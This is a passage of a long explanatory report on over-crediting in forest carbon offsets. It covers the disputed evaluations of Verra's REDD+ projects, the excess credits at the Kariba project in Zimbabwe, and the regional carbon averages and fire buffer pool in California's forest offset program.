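In humid tropical forest, D is 0.83 and F is 0.002, so the map understates the saving by 17 percent. In drier parts of Africa, where one study put D at 0.19 and F at 0.08, it understates the saving by 89 percent. An error that large is a serious problem for West's finding that the African projects had no detectable effect. The error matters much less in humid forest, where correcting it would raise an estimate of 6 percent to only about 7.

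Mitchard's team also thought that the test of the synthetic controls was too easy to pass. Ten sites had lost less than 0.5 percent of their area before the project, so a prediction could be off by more than 100 percent and still pass. The team applied two stricter tests, and 24 of 30 sites failed at least one. When they removed the filter that selected circles with similar surroundings, seven sites switched between success and failure. One Colombian project went from saving 7,000 hectares to losing 2,500 hectares more than its control. West's team had added the filter to avoid comparing projects with forests under much less threat, which weakens this evidence. Still, estimates for single projects clearly depended a lot on how the researchers chose the controls.

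The critics also found two mistakes in how West's team calculated the share of credits that were real. The team compared the emission cuts with the 89 million credits that developers expected, instead of the 65 million that Verra had issued. It also used the wrong baseline figures to convert hectares into tonnes. Correcting both mistakes raises the share of real credits from 6.1 to 9.8 percent, which still leaves about 90 percent without support.

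The Guardian's headline also went well beyond the sample studied. By Verra's count, West and colleagues had analysed 24 of its 93 registered REDD projects, all in six countries the researchers had chosen.

Verra also criticised the journalists for not publishing their calculations and for ignoring disagreements between the studies. Of the 12 Brazilian projects that both teams had examined, West's 2020 study found less deforestation in four, while Guizar-Coutiño's found less in 11. Verra called the Guizar-Coutiño study moderately reliable and stressed its finding that projects had reduced deforestation by 47 percent in their first five years. But that percentage doesn't show how many credits the projects deserved. If people would otherwise have cleared 0.4 percent of a forest each year and a project halves that, it saves 0.2 percent a year. A developer who had forecast a yearly loss of 1.2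 percent would claim to have saved 1 percent, five times the real amount.

### The 2025 reply

West and 16 co-authors returned to the dispute in a 2025 opinion article. They conceded that studies done after the event are sensitive to the choice of method and that no single method is definitive. But they disputed that developers had the advantage of local knowledge, saying that developers almost always built their baselines from satellite images, with no input from local people.

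They also questioned the developers' models. A developer can test a model by scoring how well it reproduces past deforestation, from 0 to 100 percent. In a sample of nine projects, the best model scored 11.7 percent and three scored below 1 percent. Many projects did not run this test.

The Suruí project in Brazil was an exception. Its developers used a properly tested model and drew on the knowledge of the Indigenous people who live there. Of the 12 baselines in the Brazilian Amazon that West's team examined in 2020, only the Suruí baseline had a trend that agreed with the synthetic control. The project still failed when illegal miners and cattle ranchers moved into the territory. The accuracy of a project's baseline therefore doesn't show whether the project protected forest.

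The 2025 article gives another reason to expect over-crediting. Across 75 avoided-deforestation projects, developers deducted an average of 2.6 percent for people who moved their clearing elsewhere and 4.4 percent for leakage through markets. A separate review put average leakage in the forest sector at 39.6 percent, although the estimates ranged from below zero to 100 percent. Studies that only compare deforestation inside a project with its baseline miss this problem.

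West and colleagues left the complaints about savanna controls and the forest map largely unanswered. Other researchers have since tested several of the objections.

### Testing the objections

A larger sample gave a somewhat better result. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic control to evaluate 52 projects in 12 countries. iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre where one of the authors works, reports that 21 of the 66 project units had significantly less deforestation than their controls and 11 had more. Only 19 percent of projects met their emissions targets. In Colombia, most developers had forecast more than ten times as much deforestation as the researchers estimated.

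By the end of 2022, 48 of these projects had received up to 228 million credits, and buyers had used 127 million of them to offset emissions. Only about 35 million of the 228 million, or 15 percent, were likely to represent real emission reductions. In their abstract, Tang and colleagues put the share of tradable credits supported by the evidence at 13.2 percent. Both figures are about twice West's. Tang and colleagues also found that projects in Africa did relatively well, whereas West's team had found no significant benefit there. Both teams found a large surplus of credits, but they disagree about which projects produced it.

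Verra's argument about hidden local causes is harder to test, because nobody can measure a factor no one has identified. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) took an idea from the debate about smoking. The statistician R. A. Fisher had suggested that a genetic trait might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Other researchers replied that smokers had nine times the risk of non-smokers, so the trait would have to be nine times as common among smokers to explain the whole difference.

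Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues had data on 23 projects whose developers claimed to have saved about 123,000 hectares of forest. Two projects made up about half of that area. The researchers estimated that the projects had saved about 32,000 hectares, so the developers had overstated the area by a factor of 3.9. The researchers asked how strong a hidden cause of deforestation would have to be to explain this gap.

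The strongest factor the researchers could measure was how easily people could reach the forest. In five of the 23 projects, the estimated saving already equalled or exceeded the claim. An unmeasured factor as strong as ease of access could explain the gap in five more, bringing the total to 10. A factor twice as strong could raise the total to 15, and one three times as strong to 17. Verra's objection could therefore be right about quite a few individual projects. To explain the overall surplus, though, the unmeasured factor would have to be much stronger than anything the researchers measured and make them underestimate savings consistently across projects. Nobody has proposed such a factor. The study is also an improved version of the one Verra had called moderately reliable.

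Swinfield and colleagues tested the objection that public maps miss deforestation that the developers' own maps detect, which would make the independent studies underestimate how much forest the projects had saved. In 36 project areas, however, a European Union map recorded a median loss of 0.26 percent a year, compared with 0.17 percent in the developers' reports. The two were about equal when the researchers used a different definition of deforestation. They could not repeat the test in the reference areas, because developers rarely reported the figures. The test also doesn't answer the criticism that Mitchard's team made of a different map, Global Forest Change. But three of the six evaluations that Swinfield's team brought together used the European map, and they found over-crediting too.

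### Projects that slowed deforestation and sold too many credits

The six evaluations cover 44 projects, or 45 percent of those that were producing credits by 2020. West's team did two of the evaluations, Guizar-Coutiño's did two, Tang's did one, and Swinfield's own group did a new one. West and Guizar-Coutiño also co-wrote the synthesis, so it is not an independent check on their work. Tang's study comes closer to being an independent check.

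According to the combined estimates, 36 of the 44 projects slowed deforestation, although the reduction was statistically significant for only 12. Developers had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (95 percent confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5).

These findings are compatible because a project can protect some forest and claim to have protected much more. In a group of 17 projects with detailed data, the median claim was that the project had prevented the loss of 0.95 percent of its forest each year, while the independent estimate was 0.18 percent. By these figures, the developer of a 100,000-hectare project would claim to save 950 hectares a year but save only 180. Those 180 hectares are a real benefit, but they justify only about a fifth of the credits. The University of Cambridge quoted Julia Jones, a co-author, as saying that "'bad credits' do not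 necessarily mean 'bad projects'".

A few very large projects also pushed up the overall ratio of claimed to actual savings. The typical project claimed about four times what it saved, and the ratio was also about four when the researchers left out the nine projects that had issued the most credits. For example, in an invented market of 20 projects, 18 small ones might each claim 200 hectares and save 50, a ratio of four, while two large ones each claim 4,200 and save 110. Together, the 20 projects would claim 12,000 hectares and save 1,120, a ratio of 10.7. A buyer who picked a project at random would probably do better than that ratio suggests, but a buyer who picked a credit at random would probably get it from a large project.

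The researchers also tried to identify the causes of the over-crediting. The 17 projects' reference areas were easier to reach and less forested than the projects themselves. While the projects were running, the reference areas lost a median of 0.69 percent of their forest a year, compared with 0.41 percent in the researchers' control areas, although this difference could be due to chance. Swinfield's team attributes about 57 percent of the over-crediting to the choice of reference area and about 78 percent to the forecasting models. The total exceeds 100 percent because the developers' maps seem to have detected less deforestation, which partly offset the other two effects. The breakdown is rough because the researchers had to infer what those maps recorded in the reference areas.

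The table compares the estimates. The last two rows measure hectares of forest, and the others measure credits.

| Source | Projects | Share of claims with support |
|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues, 2023 | 18 | 6% |
| The same estimate, corrected by Mitchard and colleagues | 18 | 10% |
| SourceMaterial and partners | 29 | 6% |
| Probst and colleagues | 48 | 25% |
| Tang and colleagues | 48 | 13% |
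| Swinfield and colleagues | 44 | 9% |
| Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, 2026 | 23 | 26% |

The rows are not independent, because several use the same projects and some use the same estimates, but none supports much more than a quarter of the claims. The "more than 90%" headline was therefore roughly right about the share of surplus credits in the projects studied, though the true share could well be closer to 80%. It was much less accurate about the projects themselves, most of which probably protected some forest.

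### Verra's replacement method

Verra is replacing the early methods with a single one, VM0048, under which developers no longer choose the reference area. Data providers with no direct financial stake in the number of credits calculate the average yearly deforestation across a whole jurisdiction, such as a province, over five or six years. This average is the jurisdiction's baseline, and a model of where clearing is most likely can then be used to set baselines for individual projects. The developer in the invented example could no longer choose the area near the road or extend its rising trend. Verra now reassesses baselines every six years instead of every ten, except in Peru.

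The change to new methods has been slow. In April 2026, the University of Cambridge reported major delays and said the new methods were not yet fully in use. Credits from the old methods remain on the market. A Verra spokesman told SourceMaterial in 2023 that it would be impossible to cancel old credits whose developers had followed the rules at the time, and that the market should decide what such credits are worth. Experts disagree about how good REDD+ methods have to be. West and colleagues note that technical experts resigned from the ICVCM after its contested decisions on which methods to endorse.

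Swinfield and colleagues regard VM0048 as a substantial improvement but note that its baseline is still a forecast, which assumes that the next few years will resemble the last few. In jurisdictions without a program, actual deforestation has differed from such forecasts by as much as 100 percent. These errors would roughly balance out if jurisdictions joined at random, but not if they tended to join when they expected deforestation to fall anyway, for example because a new government planned to enforce the law. People might also clear more forest before a program starts in order to raise the average. The models that divide the baseline among projects could also bring back some of the old errors.

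For these reasons, the team wants Verra to issue credits only after comparing each project with similar unprotected forest over the same years, as the independent studies did. This need not delay payment, because developers must already measure deforestation inside the project before they are paid. Some methods for tree planting and improved forest management already work this way.

Developers would find it harder to predict their income, which would depend partly on what happened in other forests. West and colleagues, who also favour comparisons of this kind, warned in 2023 that someone could deliberately damage the control areas to make a project look better, and that a long project might outlast any suitable controls. Estimates for single projects would also remain uncertain. Swinfield's team suggests that buyers spread their purchases over several projects, or that standard-setters hold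 back some credits as a margin for error. The team expects such a system to issue far fewer credits, so each would have to cost more to fund the same amount of conservation.

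## The Kariba forest project in Zimbabwe

Outside researchers did most of the work that exposed surplus forest credits, and Verra disputed much of it. But in September 2025, Verra itself announced that 15.2 million of the credits it had issued to the very large Kariba REDD+ project in Zimbabwe were surplus. By then, buyers had used most of the project's credits and the developer had left Verra's program.

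The project started in July 2011 and covered more than 750,000 hectares around Lake Kariba. Its owner, Carbon Green Investments (CGI), is a Guernsey-registered company founded by Steve Wentzel. CGI paid for schools, beekeeping and fire control, among other things, according to illuminem's *Kariba, a deliberately manufactured 'scandal'*, an opinion article defending the project.

### South Pole's part in the project

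South Pole, a Swiss company that develops and sells carbon credits, had worked on Kariba since 2010. It modelled the baseline, wrote monitoring reports for the auditors to check (e.g. Marcarini and Reimer, 2016, *Kariba REDD+ Project Monitoring & Implementation Report 2014-2016*), and found the buyers. According to South Pole's *The real facts on Kariba REDD+* (2023), the company received 25 percent of the sales revenue and paid for monitoring and audits out of that share. The company paying for the audits therefore earned more when it had more credits to sell.

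Between 2015 and 2019, when few companies wanted carbon credits, South Pole bought some of Kariba's credits itself. It says it did this to save the project from bankruptcy. Prices later rose, and these credits brought in EUR 18 million more than South Pole would have earned as a consultant.

Volkswagen, Gucci, Nestlé, Delta Air Lines and other companies paid South Pole nearly US$100 million for Kariba credits, according to The New Yorker (2023). Transparency International's *Kariba REDD+ project faces scrutiny after carbon credit integrity concerns* reports that South Pole kept 42 percent of the money rather than 25 percent, while CGI kept 30 percent and local communities got 28 percent. The two figures are probably compatible, since South Pole's trading profit would account for most of the difference. South Pole's chief executive, Renat Heuberger, wrote that CGI and the communities had together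 received US$57 million, "clearly a majority of the funds", but he counted CGI as part of the local communities.

### Five audits and a forecast

Kariba used VM0009, one of Verra's early baseline methods, and passed five audits. As Heuberger (2023) explained in *Speeding up, not slowing down climate action*, auditors came every two years and checked, among other things, how much carbon the soil and trees held. But nobody had to compare the deforestation forecast with actual deforestation in the reference area until the first ten years were over. Auditors could therefore keep approving credits while the forecast became less accurate.

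*Why we placed Kariba REDD+ on rating watch* (2023), by the carbon credit rating company BeZero Carbon, describes two warning signs. The project's baseline assumed that people would clear almost the whole forest within 30 years, at a rate of 3 percent a year, when the national rate was about 2 percent. The project had also reported no forest loss inside its boundaries. BeZero considered this highly unlikely for such a large and threatened area, and suspected that the developers had relied too much on permanent sample plots that people could recognise.

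BeZero had nevertheless rated the project AA+, which it described as a moderate likelihood that each credit represented a tonne. It thought the reference area was reasonable and distrusted satellite maps of dry African forest, in which Mitchard's team also found large errors. Sylvera, another rating company, had been more sceptical. It says in *Verra's Kariba REDD+ Decision and Market Impact Analysis* (2025) that its 2021 study found the project had overstated deforestation by 75 to 90 percent and the carbon in the forest by about 33 percent.

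### From denial to suspension

In January 2023 the Dutch news site Follow the Money published an investigation based partly on South Pole's satellite data. South Pole had estimated from this data that 27 million Kariba credits were surplus, according to *15.2 million fake carbon credits were sold from the Kariba REDD project*, an article on REDD-Monitor, a blog that opposes forest offsets.

South Pole replied that it had followed Verra's method "to the letter". But it said it suspected that deforestation in the reference area would be lower than forecast, and it held back credits for 2019 to 2021. Two weeks later it published *Fact check* (2023), whose headline said the project had not over-issued credits and never would. South Pole argued that even a cautious revision of the baseline would support the roughly 23 million credits it had sold.

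Heuberger attributed the lower deforestation to a change in government policy, notably after former president Robert Mugabe died in 2019. This can't explain much of the gap, because the first crediting period ran from 2011 to 2021.

The New Yorker published its own investigation on October 16, 2023. Wentzel told the magazine that he had no paper trail for the project's money and had moved it illegally. Verra put the project on hold the next day and said that many of the details were new to it, although Follow the Money had made the accusation of over-crediting nine months earlier. On October 27, South Pole ended its contract with CGI, saying it was not confident that the project met the standards it expected of its partners, according to BusinessLIVE's *Carbon offset firm South Pole cuts ties with Zimbabwe forest project* (2023). Heuberger resigned a few weeks later.

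### Verra's count

Verra took almost two years to check the carbon accounting. By the time of the suspension, auditors had verified almost 42 million tonnes of emission cuts, but Verra had not issued sellable credits for all of them. The table's figures come from Verra's 2025 announcement, except for the 11.6 million supported credits, which are the issued credits minus the excess.

| Kariba's emission cuts, in tonnes | Amount | What Verra did |
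|---|---|---|
| Verified by auditors | 41,955,689 | |
| Placed in the buffer pool | 5,049,473 | Cancelled them |
| Verified but never issued | 10,083,263 | Removed them |
| Issued as credits | 26,822,953 | |
| Issued and supported by the review | 11,602,433 | Left them valid |
| Issued in excess, already used | 10,321,531 | Left them valid, asked CGI to compensate |
| Issued in excess, not yet used | 4,898,989 | Asked holders to cancel them |

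Verra found that 15,220,520 credits, or 57 percent of those issued, were excess. It compared the deforestation forecast for the reference area with what later occurred there, which was "significantly lower". Verra gave neither rate in its announcement. Sylvera points out that Verra did not disclose its data sources either, so outsiders cannot check the result.

Verra treated all the unused credits as part of the excess, without working out which individual credits were surplus. Buyers had used the other 21.9 million, but the review supports only 11.6 million, leaving the shortfall of 10.3 million shown in the table. If that shortfall is spread evenly, each used credit represents a little over half a tonne.

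South Pole's leaked estimate of 27 million surplus credits may be closer to Verra's 15.2 million than it seems, because Verra counted only the surplus among issued credits. Adding the 10.1 million credits that Verra never issued brings the total to 25.3 million. The illuminem article, citing Verra's review, puts the project's real cuts at 13.6 million tonnes before the buffer contribution, which would make about 28 million of the verified tonnes surplus. South Pole may have counted in one of these ways, but it has not published its calculation, and REDD-Monitor complains that Verra never explained the difference.

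The 13.6 million tonnes that the illuminem article presents as proof that the project worked could still be too high. In its announcement, Verra described correcting the forecast for the reference area but did not mention checking the implausible report of no forest loss inside the project. If people cleared some of the protected forest, the real emissions cuts were smaller.

### The correction that never came

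VM0009 includes a procedure, which South Pole calls a "true-up", for dealing with a bad forecast. After ten years, the developer replaces the forecast with the deforestation observed in the reference area. If the project has received too many credits, it keeps them but gets no new ones until its real emission cuts match them.

The review supports 11.6 million credits for Kariba's first ten years, or about 1.16 million a year. At that rate, the project would have needed 13 more years to make up for its 15.2 million excess credits, and could not have earned new ones until about 2034. The project was due to run until 2041, so South Pole had some grounds for arguing that the credits would balance out over the project's lifetime.

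But the correction depends on the developer protecting the forest for 13 years with no new credits to sell. It also lets buyers claim emission cuts in 2021 that might not happen until the 2030s. If Verra had issued all 36.9 million credits outside the buffer pool, catching up would have taken almost 22 years, until after the project's planned end, even if everyone cooperated.

Carbon Green Investments (CGI) withdrew the project in May 2024, seven months into the investigation. It blamed long delays, poor communication and unexplained changes to its account, and said it was moving Kariba to another carbon program. Verra's spokesman replied in *Statement by Joel Finkelstein, Senior Director, Media and Advocacy* that Verra did not want to help anyone "make a clean getaway, leaving others holding the bag". The withdrawal still went ahead, and Verra lost its main means of correcting the excess,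 which was to withhold later credits.

### Who replaces the missing tonnes

Verra asked CGI to buy credits from other projects and cancel them, one for each excess credit. Kariba credits that holders cancelled voluntarily would count towards the total. South Pole announced in *Response to Verra's update on its Section 6 review into Kariba REDD+* (2025) that it had asked Verra to cancel the 2.5 million credits South Pole still held, which would leave about 12.7 million to replace. Removing the 10.1 million unissued credits doesn't reduce this number, because nobody had been able to use them.

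CGI did not agree to pay. In a letter reported in NewsDay's *Kariba carbon credits dispute escalates*, it complained of a "lack of accompanying detail" and demanded Verra's documents within seven days. It pointed out that Verra had issued the credits after five audits and questioned why Verra had not noticed a problem then. It also asked Verra to freeze the compensation process, REDD-Monitor reports.

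CGI's request for the data was reasonable, because Verra wanted millions of dollars' worth of credits from it. The five audits are a weaker defence, because the method had always provided for a later comparison with actual deforestation. Passing the earlier audits therefore did not entitle CGI to keep every credit without correction. Still, the audits make it harder for Verra to treat the excess credits as CGI's problem alone.

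The most detailed criticism of Verra's plan came from CarbonPlan, a US non-profit that analyses climate programs. Badgley, Allen and Chay (2025), in *Verra doesn't have a good solution for excess crediting*, explain that Verra's rules normally let a developer deal with excess credits by cancelling those it still owns, giving up future ones, or buying replacements. If it does none of these, Verra can impose sanctions on its account. But Kariba had no future credits to give up, and CGI no longer had an account to sanction.

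Verra would struggle to pay for replacement credits itself. Badgley and colleagues estimate that replacing the 10.3 million used credits would cost about US$37 million, at US$3.60 each for the lowest-rated REDD+ credits. Verra had less than US$24 million in net assets at the start of 2025. Even US$37 million would probably buy too little, because the independent evaluations of other REDD+ projects support at best about a quarter of the claimed benefit. At that rate, 10.3 million typical credits might represent fewer than 3 million tonnes.

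The buffer pool held 72 million credits, and covering the used excess would have taken about 14 percent of them. In October 2023, Verra said the pool could "handle even this unique and extraordinary situation". Two years later, a spokesperson told Trellis that Verra had never designed the pool to cover over-issuance (*Volkswagen and TotalEnergies face risks over 'limbo' carbon credits*, 2025). This was only a partial reversal, because Verra's 2023 statement had also listed compensation from the developer as the remedy for excess credits. Using the pool for Kariba would also leave less to cover fires and similar losses at other projects, which is a good reason to protect it. But if neither the developer nor the pool replaces the excess credits, the emissions they were used to offset will remain uncompensated.

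Badgley and colleagues point out that a developer who discovers a large excess can stay and work for years without new credits, or leave and keep the money from those already sold. They warn that developers could even seek too many credits from the start, planning to leave later. Nobody has shown that CGI planned this, and it left more than a year before Verra announced the size of the excess. Whatever CGI's motive was, the incentive to leave is strongest for the projects with the largest excess.

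### What happened to the "carbon neutral" claims

Verra's decision left the buyers' records untouched. Trellis lists several companies that had relied on Kariba credits:

| Company | Kariba credits used | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | More than 1 million, 2021–2022 | At least some for "carbon neutral" ID. Buzz vehicles in Europe |
| Nespresso | Almost 400,000 | A 2021 carbon-neutral claim for coffee capsules |
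| ProxiFuel, owned by TotalEnergies | Almost 190,000, 2021–2023 | Offsets for customers' heating oil |
| VistaJet | More than 150,000, 2020–2023 | Offsets for private-jet flights |

If the excess is spread evenly over all used credits, Volkswagen's first million credits covered only about 530,000 tonnes. A Volkswagen spokesperson told Trellis that Verra had confirmed the credits' status would not change and that Volkswagen did not need to act. TotalEnergies said it had stopped using Kariba credits after The New Yorker's article and had asked Verra to cancel those it still held. The operator of the Kia Forum, an arena in Los Angeles, used 22,000 Kariba credits in February 2025, while the project was under investigation.

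A credit that is valid in Verra's registry may still be weak evidence for an advertising claim. German courts have ruled against Apple and BP in cases about the quality of credits behind carbon-neutral claims, and Trellis suggests that Verra's finding could lead to new cases over Kariba.

### The auditors review their own audits

Verra also faced allegations about trophy hunting in the project area, missing money and unfair treatment of local communities. It asked the auditors who had originally approved the project to review it again. In 2026, Verra announced that the auditors had found no evidence of a breach of its rules on trophy hunting, benefit sharing or financial compliance during the period they audited.

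This is weak evidence that nothing was wrong. The auditors were judging their own work, using site visit reports, interviews and financial records from years before the allegations emerged. Verra acknowledged that CGI's withdrawal had prevented the auditors from gathering new evidence. The withdrawal also hampered the correction of the credits. Verra says a similar project would now face stricter rules on sharing benefits and disclosing finances.

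South Pole welcomed the outcome in *Response to Verra's final update on its Section 6 review* (2026). It said Verra's review had confirmed that South Pole applied the carbon accounting method correctly, and it blamed the remaining excess on the withdrawal, which had stopped the true-up. If South Pole is right about the method, a developer could follow Verra's rules, pass every audit and still receive more than twice the credits it should have. Neither Verra, when it announced the auditors' findings, nor South Pole, in its response, reported any compensation from CGI.

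## California's forest offsets and the risk of fire

California's state government runs an offset program in which forest owners have earned surplus credits because of how the rules define an average forest. This happened without a careless auditor or a mistaken forecast like the one that produced the surplus at Kariba.

The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's climate regulator, requires companies responsible for about three quarters of the state's emissions to hold a permit for each tonne they emit. Companies can use offset credits in place of a few permits. CARB's *California's Compliance Offset Program* (2021) lists the limit as 8 percent until 2020, 4 percent for emissions from 2021 to 2025, and 6 percent from 2026 to 2030. As in the CDM, surplus credits add to total emissions. By October 2021 CARB had issued about 229 million credits, about 187 million of them to forest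 projects. The forests can be anywhere in the continental United States or in parts of coastal Alaska.

### Credits for carbon already in the trees

Most of these credits go to "improved forest management" projects, in which an owner agrees to keep more carbon in a forest than it would otherwise hold, for example by waiting longer between harvests. The owner measures the carbon in the forest, then models how logging and growth would change it over the next 100 years without the project. The first batch of credits comes from a simple comparison:

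upfront credits = carbon in the forest today − average carbon in the baseline over 100 years

CARB then deducts credits for leakage, measurement uncertainty and the buffer pool. The upfront payment helps cover the cost of starting a project and gives owners a reason to protect forests that hold a lot of carbon.

An owner earns more credits by forecasting heavy logging, so CARB set a floor on the baseline. The baseline average can't fall below "common practice", the average carbon per acre in similar forests across the region, calculated from US Forest Service survey plots. Owners therefore can't claim that they would have razed the whole forest. Pacific Forest Trust, a conservation group that works with forest owners, defended the floor in *"Massive Over-Crediting" of California's forest offsets?* (2021), pointing out that it stops owners from earning credits for not depleting their land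 below the average of their neighbours' forests.

Most owners forecast enough logging to reach the floor. *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* (Badgley, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) found that the baseline was within 5 percent of common practice, the regional average, in 89 percent of projects, and that the median gap was zero. According to one project's documents, its developer used an optimisation technique to bring the baseline as close to common practice as possible. In practice, the regional average determines how many upfront credits a forest earns. Upfront credits made up about 63 percent of all credits in California's program.

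### Two forests and one average

The Southern Cascades region, which has more projects than any other, stretches inland from the wet Pacific coast. It combines three zones that the Forest Service treats separately. Mixed conifer forest holds an average of 150.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre in the wettest zone, 120.6 in the next and 100.6 in the driest. CARB's common practice figure for all three is 121.8.

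Imagine two owners, each with 10,000 acres of forest that is exactly average for its zone. Neither plans to change how they manage it.

| Invented owners, real averages | Wettest zone | Driest zone |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon in the forest, tonnes per acre | 150.5 | 100.6 |
| Common practice, tonnes per acre | 121.8 | 121.8 |
| Difference | +28.7 | −21.2 |
| Upfront credits before deductions | 287,000 | 0 |

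The first owner's credits would be worth about US$3.9 million at US$13.67 each, the price that Badgley and colleagues used. The same land would earn no upfront credits if it were compared with other forests in its own zone.

The regional average may be accurate, and the errors would roughly cancel out if every owner had to take part and those below the average had to pay for the difference. But taking part is voluntary and nobody pays for being below average, so owners in the wettest zone have a strong reason to enrol and owners in the driest have little. Badgley and colleagues found that projects in the Southern Cascades did cluster in the wettest zone. Economists call this adverse selection, which happens when people know more about their own situation than whoever is making them an offer, and those who accept are the ones for whom the offer is too generous.

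Owners also know whether they plan to log when they decide whether to join. Suppose two neighbours in the wettest zone could each earn US$3.9 million from credits. One expects to make US$6 million from logging that the project would rule out, so she turns the credits down. The other never meant to log, so he signs up. The program then pays for a forest that its owner was not going to log, while the first neighbour's forest remains unprotected.

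The second owner does give something up, because she has to keep the carbon in place for 100 years. Without that commitment, she might later decide to log the land or sell it to someone who would. Pacific Forest Trust cites the Pacific Lumber Company as a warning that a forest full of old trees won't necessarily stay that way. This is a fair argument for paying some owners of dense forest, but it doesn't justify using a dry forest to decide how much to pay the owner of a wet one.

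### Measuring the surplus

Badgley and colleagues transcribed the public records of 65 projects, which had received 102.1 million upfront credits. They first reproduced CARB's own calculations, so that any later difference would come from the choice of average. Then they trained an algorithm on the Forest Service's plots to recognise forest types from their mix of tree species, and used it to classify each project. Finally, they averaged only the plots of the matching type in the same region and calculated how many credits the project would have earned with that average as its floor.

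They estimated that 30.0 million credits, or 29.4 percent, were surplus, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 20.5 million to 38.6 million. The surplus credits were worth about US$410 million. The interval accounts for sampling error in the Forest Service's data, but not all of the uncertainty in the method.

In one Southern Cascades project, Douglas fir and tanoak, a broadleaf tree, made up three quarters of the forest. Douglas fir forests in that region hold an average of 122.5 tonnes per acre and tanoak forests 192.4, but CARB's figure also included ponderosa pine from drier land, at 60.4. About half of the project's credits were surplus. In New Mexico, the rules allowed the owner of a mountain forest to enrol it as pinyon and juniper woodland, for which CARB had set common practice at zero, and the project earned 4.4 million upfront credits. Badgley and colleagues found that the forest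 held less carbon than the average for its kind, so all of its credits were surplus. These credits made up about a seventh of the total surplus. CARB later raised the figure for pinyon and juniper woodland to 8.74 tonnes per acre.

Estimates for single projects can be very uncertain. For one spruce forest in Alaska, the researchers estimated that 13.4 percent of the credits were surplus, but the interval ran from below zero, which would mean the owner had received too few, to 36.7 percent. A handful of projects did seem to have received too few credits, several of them in coastal forests that are now mostly tanoak, possibly because past owners cut the more valuable conifers. If the conifers grow back, CARB's higher average may suit these forests better than the researchers' average.

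The 29.4 percent does not include surplus credits issued to owners who had no intention of logging. The researchers corrected the average but assumed that every owner would otherwise have logged down to it. The true share of surplus credits could therefore be much higher.

### CARB's defence

CARB rejected the study, objecting that the researchers had examined only common practice, while the rules also require owners to consider laws, logging costs and timber revenue when they set a baseline. The rules do require this, but it can't have raised many baselines by much, since nearly all baselines ended up at or close to the minimum allowed.

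CARB also argued that the researchers' averages could be less reliable because each used fewer survey plots, and that someone could bias such an average by picking convenient plots. A smaller sample usually increases the error, but plots from similar forests vary less, and the researchers' confidence interval accounts for both effects. The researchers published their code and data, so CARB could have checked how they chose the plots.

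The dispute is partly about what additionality means. In a letter reproduced in ProPublica's *The California Air Resources Board Challenges Our Carbon Credits Investigations. We Respond*, CARB said that any increase in carbon above its baseline is additional, and that courts had upheld its definition and methods. By that definition, a project that follows the rules can't be over-credited. But a court can find a rule lawful without deciding whether the forest would have been logged. CARB also complained that nobody had proved any cheating. ProPublica replied that it had never alleged any, since the rules allowed everything it described.

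CARB's strongest point about the wider program is that the agency doesn't subtract credits when it reports the state's emissions, so surplus credits can't make California appear to have met its targets. But they can still let companies emit more than the cap was supposed to allow. CARB also notes that roughly half of the forest credits have gone to Tribal and Alaska Native projects, and that some tribes have used the money to buy back land.

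### What satellites showed

If CARB's baselines were realistic, private forests without credits should have been losing carbon until they reached the regional average. *Using remote sensing to quantify the additional climate benefits of California* (Coffield, Vo and colleagues, 2022) uses satellite data to compare all 37 projects inside California with nearby private forests.

Most of the projects were near the coast, where forests had been gaining carbon for decades. From 1986 to 2012, before the projects started, carbon in both the project areas and the surrounding private forests grew by 1.0 to 1.1 percent a year. Coastal forests outside the program kept gaining carbon afterwards. Among 16 projects that had started by 2014, carbon growth slowed in 12 and rose in four, but none of the increases was statistically significant. Logging had not decreased on most project land either.

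Two timber companies seem to have chosen their project land in opposite ways. Green Diamond chose stands with twice as much tanoak as the rest of its land and a sixth as much redwood, which is far more valuable as timber. Sierra Pacific Industries chose land that it had logged 27 percent more than its other properties and where trees were probably going to grow back anyway.

The carbon maps ended in 2017, three years after the newest of the 16 projects began, but a project has to last a century. They also showed much slower growth than the owners reported, partly because satellites tend to underestimate carbon in very dense forest. The logging data ran to 2021 and are more convincing. Three of the researchers had also worked on the 2021 study, although the two studies used different methods and data.

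### Slow changes to the rules

In 2021 CARB said it would update the forest protocol after finishing its 2022 climate plan. Pacific Forest Trust, which had defended the protocol against the over-crediting study, was still complaining of "stale protocols" in an August 2026 presentation, *Improving CARB Offset Protocols*. It said the rules had gone a decade without a scientific update. It was mainly concerned about fire and the amount of money leaving the state, and it was promoting a new type of credit for permanently protected land in California.

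A 2025 law requires CARB to report on the use of offsets by December 31, 2026 and update every offset protocol by January 1, 2029, according to CARB's *Senate Bill 840 (Limón, Monique) Greenhouse gases* (2025). The update must reflect the best available science, and CARB must consider academic research and the methods of the new Paris Agreement scheme (California's *Health and Safety Code section 38562.3*).

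Washington State, which had copied California's forest protocol for its own carbon market, has moved faster, adopting a revised version in June 2026 to better reflect local forests. The Washington Department of Ecology's *Chapter 173-446 WAC* lists a new dataset of forest areas and a map of the buffer contributions required for wildfire and disease.

### A hundred years of fire insurance

Even a credit that represents a real tonne is only good while the tree stands. California requires forest owners to keep credited carbon stored for 100 years, and relies on a buffer pool to cover fires and other losses they can't control. The size of the pool depends on a list of risks. Under the 2015 protocol, each project contributes the following shares of its credits:

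| Risk over 100 years | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Wildfire | 2–4% |
| Disease and insects | 3% |
| Wind, ice, floods and other natural disasters | 3% |
| Bankruptcy, overcutting and other human causes | 1–9% |

Suppose 25 projects have each earned a million credits. If each contributes 4 percent for wildfire, or 40,000 credits, the total is one million. That is enough to replace the credits from one of the 25 forests if it burns completely, once in a century. CARB can use any credit in the pool for any kind of loss, but credits used for fires are no longer available for disease or bankruptcy.

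Badgley and colleagues examined these rates in *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized* (2022) and knew of no analysis that justified them. The rates are the same for forests in upstate New York and the arid West. They make no allowance for a warming climate, and drought isn't mentioned.

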